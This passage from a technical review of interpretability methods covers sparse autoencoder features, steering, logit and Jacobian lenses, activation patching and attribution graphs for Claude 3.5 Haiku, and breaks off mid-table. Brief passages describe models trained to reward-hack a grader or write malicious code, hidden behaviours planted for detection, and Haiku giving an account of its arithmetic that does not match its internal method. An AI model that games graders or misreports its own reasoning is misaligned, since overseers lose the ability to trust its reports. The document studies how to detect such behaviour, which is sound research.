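*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for searching and checking these pages. It covers Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers. The autoencoder at each layer turns a vector of 2,304 entries into 16,384 feature values, so there are about 426,000 features in all. Li and colleagues divide the work into identifying a feature, interpreting it and validating the interpretation.

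In one of the two worked cases, a user types "plant". The system suggests a more precise query about cultivation and agriculture, compares the wording of that query with every label, and ranks the layers by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels each one contains. The user chooses layer 4. This search uses only the labels, not the activations, so a feature with a wrong label appears under the wrong concept, and a relevant feature with a poor label may not appear at all. The map that the user then browses is also based on the labels. It is a UMAP projection of them, so features shown as neighbouring dots have similar descriptions but may be active on quite different text.

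The user picks feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The system arranges sample passages on a grid, ranking them on one axis by how strongly they activate the feature and on the other by how closely their meaning matches the label. If the label is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. A passage with high activation but low similarity shows something the label leaves out, while one with low activation but high similarity shows that the label is too broad. One passage that stands out for its high activation and low similarity uses "plant" to mean a factory. The user concludes that the feature mainly picks up the word "plant" while associating it with botany.

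This display improves on a bare list of top examples because it highlights the cases that count against the label. However, it includes only the exceptions that occur in the sampled passages.

To check an interpretation, users can enter their own text and see which tokens activate the feature. In the other worked case, a user looking for superheroes found that feature 9638 was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that the feature concerns characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general. Telling these two readings apart requires an example that fits only one of them, which a list of the strongest examples would include only by luck.

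### Tidy labels for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a comparison similar to the one with random directions in the BERT experiment. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were random numbers. These models had learned nothing, so none of their features could reflect anything learned from text.

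The researchers used the Pythia family of open models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 label them. To score a label, they marked tokens in a text and asked Llama to judge, from the label alone, whether the marked tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers.

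Heap and colleagues' negative control helps to explain why. In the random models, each token still starts from the same vector every time it occurs, so a feature can respond to a single word and a label naming that word will be correct. When they replaced the starting vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, label scores fell to about chance. The labels for the random models therefore correctly described the input text, because the random network had preserved enough information about it for the autoencoder to find.

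A different measurement did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A feature that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models the features were active on only one or a few tokens throughout. So a page of examples that all contain the same word deserves more suspicion than a page of examples that share a topic but no words, although Heap and colleagues warn that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

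Other evidence is more favourable to the labels. Heap and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Their own smallest models showed a similar gap, which narrowed as the models grew. They also cite research on chess models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They leave open the possibility that autoencoders find such structure in trained language models, and claim only that a high average label score does not prove it.

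*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the control by keeping a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and making the autoencoder partly random. In one version, each feature's direction began as a random vector and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that vector throughout training (1 means the same direction). Labels for this version scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing.

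Partly random directions still leave considerable room for learning, however. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6, while two unrelated random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Versions with less freedom did worse. When the directions could not move at all, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variation in the activations, compared with 79% when they could move a little and 85% for the fully trained version. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the random weights that decide which text activates each feature, only about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7. The results show that the usual scores reward autoencoders that have learned rather little, but they do not show that learning makes no difference.

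A further test used artificial data with 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. If autoencoders behave the same way on real models, a gallery of labelled features is a poor guide to the rarer concepts a model represents, and not finding a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept.

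### Does the label predict the feature?

A label written from a feature's strongest examples is meant to describe the feature on all text, including text that activates it only weakly. As early as 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* addressed this gap by scoring its labels a second time on only random fragments, and concluded that their high scores did not come from testing on top examples.

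Korznikov and colleagues test labels on weak activations as well as strong ones. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of a feature's strongest passages and writes a label. A separate run of the same model then uses the label to predict which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of these passages activate it, at varying strengths, and the other half are random passages that do not. Labels for trained autoencoders score 0.90 on average, which means they are informative about unseen text.

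But a single accuracy figure can hide important failures. A label would score 0.90 if it was right about all 50 inactive passages and 40 of the 50 active ones, and the ten it missed could all be those with the weakest activation. The even split also makes the test easier than ordinary use. Suppose a label is right about 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, and the feature is active in 1% of all passages. Out of 10,000 passages, the label would correctly predict activation in 90 and wrongly predict it in another 990, so only about 8% of its positive predictions would be right.

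*ConceptViz* lets a user try new sentences by hand. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) does this on a large scale by generating new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples and checking whether they activate it too. Many features with convincing labels often stayed inactive on these texts. Human judges could not tell the generated texts from the real examples, so poor imitations are unlikely to explain the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew wider, which is a problem because designers widen them to find more specific concepts. The study kept only features that remain active on shortened text, so it may have favoured simple ones, and it leaves the strength of activation to future work.

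*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests the label itself in a similar way. A language model receives only the label and writes varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should activate the feature strongly. It is told to match the label unambiguously, so the test covers clear cases and gives little evidence about borderline ones, such as the factory.

A persuasive label can be a poor predictor, as an older study of attention heads shows. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) had GPT-4 describe when particular heads in GPT-2 help to predict a given word. Some descriptions are neat, such as one head helping to predict "number" in rankings ("peaked at number one") and another doing so in phrases like "passport number". On new prompts, however, the descriptions scored 0.575 on average in the best setting, where guessing would give about 0.5. Neo and colleagues confirm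 with a random baseline that this is better than chance, but a reader who saw only the neat cases would expect a much higher score.

### Turning a feature up

All these tests concern the text that activates a feature. Steering tests what the feature does to the model's output. The program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing:

$$x' = x + s\,d$$

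Here d is the feature's direction and s is the strength, which can be negative. If the model starts writing about plants when s goes up, the direction has some causal connection with plants. Deleting grammatical information from BERT served a similar purpose for probes.

In the *ConceptViz* example, the user steered feature 983 on a prompt about walking into the most beautiful garden in the world. A higher strength produced more plants and botanical words, and a negative strength moved the text towards surroundings and feelings. The prompt already makes plants likely, so the shift is less impressive than it would be on an unrelated prompt. The result also doesn't explain why the feature is active on text about factories, because the text that activates a feature can differ from the text produced by adding its direction.

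Steering had a poor reputation by 2025. In the AxBench benchmark, a model follows ordinary instructions while one feature is turned up, and GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the labelled concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes it 0. Autoencoder features scored worse than simple alternatives, including asking for the concept in the prompt.

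Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the labels were part of the problem. They took their labels from tags, such as "baseball", that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and matched the feature to the tag that this share predicted best. This procedure gives no special role to a feature's strongest examples. With the new labels, steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. Steering still scored below prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed on the rating for including the concept.

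Jørgensen and Hansen present steering as protection against the BERT illusion, since a label that fits only one corpus should fail when the feature has to produce the concept. This is a strong argument for labels that pass, but it applies to a selected group. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, among tags with enough posts, and chose the steering strength separately for each match. When they reran the test with 100 randomly chosen features and the usual Neuronpedia labels, steering performed about as poorly as in the original benchmark. There is therefore less reason to trust a typical Neuronpedia label. They also call steering "controlled damage" to the model, and recommend it for research more than for products.

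A successful intervention does not show that the autoencoder has found the model's own units either. Korznikov and colleagues tested edits such as transferring feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", to make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris. The partly random autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. These edits change a chosen set of features together, so they don't test steering with one labelled feature. But they show that an intervention can succeed with directions that training has only adjusted slightly.

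In 2026 the disagreement is mostly about what a labelled feature is evidence of. Jørgensen and Hansen think that autoencoders partly live up to their early promise, while Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on the method. The two positions are compatible, because a direction can have a predictable effect on the output without being a unit that the model uses in its computation. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several remaining faults in autoencoders, including duplicate features, features that are never active, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last is the most serious for a display. If a second training run yields a different set of features, the page for feature 983 describes only one autoencoder's way of dividing up the model's activations, and another autoencoder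 might have given the botanical plant and the factory separate features.

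## Reading intermediate layers as words, and testing them by replacement

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, also puts words to an activation, but without training a second network. It runs the activations of earlier layers through the model's own output step, which gives every token a score, or logit.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page that lets people with no background in machine learning use this method. Its main example runs on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A chatbot would show its user only these answers.

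### A word in every cell

The logit lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ for one token position, and norm rescales it as the model does before its output step. The output matrix W_U then turns the result into scores. At the last layer, this gives the model's actual prediction. At layer 20, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining 60 layers left the activation unchanged.

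Suppose that activations have only two entries, that the output matrix uses them as the scores for "Paris" and "France", in that order, and that there is no rescaling. An activation of (1, 3) then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.12 and "France" 0.88, so the lens shows "France".

The usual display is a grid with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked token, with darker shading for a higher probability. Clicking on a cell opens the ranked list. Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so it takes up four rows. The prompt has ten tokens and the model has 80 layers, so the grid has 800 cells. The answer, "Rome", is in the last cell of the last row.

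The other rows also end in a prediction, because the model predicts a next token at each position. At "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", it predicts what follows "The Colosseum", and "Rome" would be a strange continuation. Yet at layer 40 "Rome" is among the ten highest-ranked tokens there, while the token the model eventually predicts is not. The lens has apparently picked up a fact about the Colosseum that the model needs only at the end of the prompt.

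In the other prompt, the layer-20 activation at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The model may have worked out the country by this point and be about to work out the city, but the ranking alone doesn't establish this.

### Words that the later layers change

Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. In one example of overwriting, a participant at a workshop they held gave a smaller Llama model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model answered "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A chart of the intermediate layers alone would have suggested a stereotyped answer.

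The other problem is that the output matrix only has to fit the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that an earlier layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. In the two-entry example, suppose the later layers double the second entry and swap it with the first. The activation (1, 3) becomes (6, 1), and the model predicts "Paris". The high second entry at the earlier layer therefore led to "Paris", although the lens labelled it "France".

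In some models, the logit lens fails obviously. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a prompt on which it produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. Readers can tell that something is wrong when they see a grid of nonsense, but a sensible word like "France" might be wrong for the same reason without any visible sign.

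The tuned lens is a trained correction. For each layer, it learns a matrix A_ℓ and a list of constants b_ℓ, and reads the activation as

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

Training brings this readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction at the same position. In the two-entry example, the matrix could learn the doubling and the swap. The 2023 paper reports that the corrected readouts are much closer to the final predictions than the logit lens readouts are. It also reports that the features with the most influence on the corrected readouts influence the model itself.

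But a readout trained to match the final prediction may leave out the steps that lead to it. At the token "um", the lens is trained to predict the token that follows "The Colosseum", so a well-trained lens might show a word such as "is" instead of the "Rome" that appeared with the logit lens. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

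### Estimating what an activation leads to

That evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens. To construct it, they measure how a small change to an activation would change the vectors at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. They average it over about 1,000 ordinary texts to get one matrix per layer:

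$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here t is the position of the activation, t' is that position or any later one, and E is the average over texts and positions. *U-Space* (2026) explains that the logit lens treats the remaining layers as doing nothing, while the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average effect. Because the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later positions, it can in principle show "Rome" at "um", which training a lens to predict the next token would discourage.

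According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, where the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer. They also examined two models trained to misbehave. The readouts included "reward" and "bias" for the model trained to exploit the biases of the program that graded its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" for the model disposed to write malicious code. Barez and colleagues say that adding or subtracting the lens's direction for a word can steer a model towards or away from that concept, which is better evidence than a readout alone.

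The Jacobian lens still produces single tokens, so "photo" might mean photographs or be the first piece of "photoperiodism". Its readouts were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readouts were noisy, and later ones mostly repeated the output. If the same range applied to Llama, the lens would be little help with the activation at "Tower", which is at layer 20 of 80, or 25% of the way through.

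Results from other researchers are mixed. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then decoded the differences between the altered and original models and checked how high a word naming the behaviour ranked. For differences in the weights, the Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because the same unrelated tokens appeared in many layers. A refined version, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent readouts, put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. For differences in activations, both versions helped with only some of the hidden behaviours. Unlike an auditor, the researchers also knew which word to look for.

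The lens misses some directions because it averages their effects across contexts. If a direction raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show mathematically that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. They take no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness for information available to many mental processes at once. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the lens only for description, and states that its readouts are not evidence that a model uses the information they show.

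### Three runs and one copied activation

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation, and it takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, called the source, and the program saves its activations. In the second, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, called the target, and gives "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the program replaces the activation at "um" with the one saved from "Tower", which is at the same position in its prompt. The model then computes the remaining 60 layers as usual, and attention carries the effects of the change to later positions.

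The third run ends in "Paris", even though the top-ranked token in the cell at "Tower" is "France". Perhaps the activation identifies the Eiffel Tower, and later layers retrieve its city because the prompt requires one. If so, copying the same activation into "The Colosseum is in the country of" should produce "France". Patching can test this explanation because it shows how the rest of the model uses the activation, whereas the ranked list shows only which tokens the output step would produce from it directly.

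The user copies the entire activation, which contains 8,192 numbers, and the ranked list is one way of summarising them. The change to "Paris" could therefore come from information about the Eiffel Tower that appears nowhere near the top of the list. Lincroft and colleagues think the patch also establishes that the output depended on the tokens the user had read in the cell, but that conclusion seems too strong.

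The lens can also show a readable word in an activation that has no effect on the answer. At the last layer, no attention step remains to carry information from "Tower" to the end of the prompt, so copying the activation at "Tower" cannot change the answer.

### How far the answer moves

Reporting only the final word can make an effect look more complete than it is. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is -4 in the target run, 6 in the source run and 1 in the patched run. The answer changes to "Paris", but the difference has moved by only 5 of the 10 points between the target and source runs.

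Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure patches this way, as a fraction of the effect of switching the whole prompt. If the two prompts have the same length, copying the activations at every position in one layer gives a fraction of exactly 1, because everything the model computes afterwards depends only on those activations. Copying only one position may give a smaller fraction. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model completes film reviews whose positive and negative versions differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the layer-2 activation at either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word.

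The Colosseum patch leaves a similar mixture of activations. It replaces the activation at "um", but those for the first three pieces of "Colosseum" still come from the original prompt, and later positions can use them.

### What else could have produced "Paris"?

A successful patch shows that the copied activation was sufficient to change the answer in that context. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often then call the patched component *the* mechanism, although other components might have worked as well. Copying the activation from "Tower" at layer 10, or from the last position at layer 60, might also have produced "Paris".

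To test whether the activation is necessary, a researcher can copy in the opposite direction, putting the activation from "um" into the Eiffel Tower run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace". One attention head picks up "Nobel", and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Copying the neuron's output from a working run into a broken one restores the behaviour. Copying only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Copying from the broken run into the working one shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both words, while copying only in the first direction would have revealed just one part of the circuit.

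Researchers normally repeat a patch across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The Colosseum pair allows 800 single patches, one for each cell of the grid, and 50 pairs of landmarks would require 40,000. PatchLens deliberately allows only one layer and position at a time. Its designers also check the prompts in its guided lessons in advance to make sure the results are clear. This is sensible for teaching, but success on those prompts is weak evidence of how often patches succeed in general.

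*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing new families of prompts and copying in unrelated activations as a control. An activation from a prompt about bread, for example, might also stop the model from answering "Rome". If the model then answered with a random word, the control would show only that the position matters. If it answered "Paris", the original patch would no longer be evidence about the Eiffel Tower.

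### When other components make up the loss

Testing whether a component is necessary is hard because removing it may change what the others contribute. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the smallest GPT-2 and the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". In the intact model, "Mary" scores 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, which would ordinarily suggest they hardly matter.

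Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. When researchers remove them together with the original three, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head separately. Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone. This measure ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the measure failed to find the backups. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

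Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant until something fails. They argue that many of these components push against the main one all the time, and that removing the main one takes away what they were responding to. They describe a component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the strength of the main component's signal, from 1 in the normal run through 0 when the signal is gone to -1 when the program has swapped in the signal for the opposite answer. If a component has an own contribution of 0.5 and γ is -1.5, it lowers the correct answer's score by 1 in the normal run and raises it by 0.5 when λ is 0. An observer would think that a backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule throughout.

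Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 responded to its strength, and 52 of those pushed against it. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well, which suggests that the components respond gradually rather than switching abruptly. However, the researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not apply to other components. In the GPT-2 task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule.

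On either account, if the model still answered "Rome" after someone erased the activation at "um", this would not show that the activation had been unimportant. Ahmad and colleagues' results also apply to patching, because their strongest intervention within the normal range is a swap. A patch that moves the answer only slightly may have moved it further before other components pushed it back.

### The right answer by an unusual route

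Copying an activation can also put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a small worked example in which an intervention changes a decision only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The intervention's success therefore doesn't show how the network normally decides.

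*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether this can happen in language models by building hidden pathways into four of them, with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts, but they could influence the answer if an intervention pushed the activations outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off then showed which successful patches had relied on them.

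Besides copying whole activations, Liu and Chen used a method that learns which part of an activation to copy, by training it to produce the desired answer. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In 81–100% of the learned patches' successes on this task, most of the effect came from hidden pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Training rewards the right answer however the patch produces it, so the learned patch tends to use whichever pathway is easy to find.

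In the film review example, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying a learned part of the final activation moved the answer three times as far as copying all of it. The effects of the parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have pushed the answer back by twice the whole effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training to aim for the effect of the whole activation. A larger effect from a learned patch is therefore not stronger evidence that the patch has isolated the right concept.

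The planted pathways show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen looked at successful patches that copied a whole activation, as PatchLens does, and found that none relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the known cases in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The Llama model that answered "Paris" is also ten times the size of the largest model they tested.

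## Tracing the steps to one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The patch that turned "Rome" into "Paris" tested a single activation, which someone had to choose. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method that tries to draw all the important steps between a prompt and one predicted token in a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

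One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

### A replacement with readable parts

Because single neurons rarely stand for one concept, Ameisen and colleagues trained another network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the multi-layer perceptrons with features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a perceptron and predicts what comes out. At layer ℓ it computes

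$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the model's activation at that layer, a lists the feature values, and ŷ is the predicted output of the layer's perceptron. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature that reads from layer 3 contribute to the output of layer 3 and every later layer. Models often reinforce the same information over several layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent all of those repetitions, which keeps the diagrams shorter.

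Training reduces the error in ŷ and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 of them are active at each token.

The transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the perceptrons. When Ameisen and colleagues ran one in place of the perceptrons in a small research model with 18 layers, the most likely token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had excluded those that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

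To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They run the prompt through Haiku, record the difference between each perceptron's output and the transcoder's estimate of it, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also copy the attention weights from that run and hold them fixed. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. This would happen even with a poor transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

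### From millions of connections to a few boxes

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors and the likeliest outputs. With attention fixed, the influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is a product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here a_s is the value of the source feature, and w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a value of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 3 and an error node contributes -1, the total is 4. This is above a threshold of 2.5, so the "Austin" feature becomes active. Without "Texas", the total would be 2 and the "Austin" feature would stay inactive, a prediction researchers can test.

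Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the less important ones. It ignores the signs and converts the inputs to each node into shares. In the example, "Texas" gets 1/3, the capital feature 1/2 and the error 1/6. The program then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

In this formula, A is the table of shares. If the "Austin" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to the final answer, "Texas" has an influence of 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, through that path. A direct connection with a share of 0.1 would raise the total for "Texas" to 0.3. By default, the program keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

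The resulting graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers label the features, mainly by reading text that activates them, and group those with similar roles into boxes. Most published diagrams show these boxes. To test a diagram, researchers suppress or swap the features in a box in the original model and check whether later boxes and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and boxes before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels or boxes to fit the results.

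### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" box promotes "Texas", and the "capital" box promotes "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

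They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching set of "California" features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and never mentioned California. Some later part of the model must use information about the state to select the capital.

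The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step path. The swap does not show how much each path contributes to the answer the model gives without intervention, because a strong enough intervention could override the shortcut.

Some of the evidence for such diagrams is also weaker than it looks. When attention is fixed, a direct connection between two features is almost certain to pass an intervention test, because the test relies on the same connection that the program used to draw the line. If someone suppresses "Dallas", the fall in "Texas" may therefore be close to automatic. Later effects are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

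Researchers often have to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero changes the output too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. A feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so there is some risk that an intervention produces the expected answer through an unusual internal state, as Liu and Chen found with learned patches.

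### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. Another path deals only with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. Of all the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Haiku answers "95".

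Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku in a chat how it had reached the answer. The reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph for Haiku's answer in that chat contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt, and the researchers found nothing like the method in the reply. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its actual method of adding developed separately during training.

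To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for a first number ending in 6. Haiku then confidently answered "98", as though it were adding two numbers ending in 9. When they reversed the feature for the 9 instead, it answered "91", although adding two numbers ending in 6 would give 92. They advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

The answer "98" is consistent with carrying, since a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also carry the 1 and get 98. Better evidence against carrying is that reversing either last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. If Haiku worked out the tens by carrying, disrupting the last digits should disrupt the tens as well. The explanation in the chat is therefore doubtful as an account of the main calculation, although the graph is incomplete and the parts it leaves out could include a carrying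 step.

Arithmetic also allows an unusually thorough check of the labels. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and one for last digits appears as a regular grid. Before making these plots, they had labelled features from ordinary text and made many mistakes. For example, they labelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually followed it. They expect such errors to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

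### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to measure precisely, and that their published examples are successes and a biased sample. The Dallas and addition examples therefore show what the method can find on a favourable prompt.

Attention accounts for many of the failures. The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. They describe the graphs as essentially useless in many such cases. They found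 features for correct answers by hand, and interventions showed that these were crucial, but much of their account of how the features direct attention is conjecture.

Error nodes, which have no inputs and no readable meaning, can also hide the important step. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

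A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are suppressed when it recognises a name. Explaining why it answered a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing that these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin", but choosing such a comparison requires some idea of what to look for.

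### Can a readable diagram be faithful?

The trade-off between size and coverage is easiest to see in a graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned to different degrees. For this graph, the small research model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or removed nodes.

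| Share of influence kept in pruning | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
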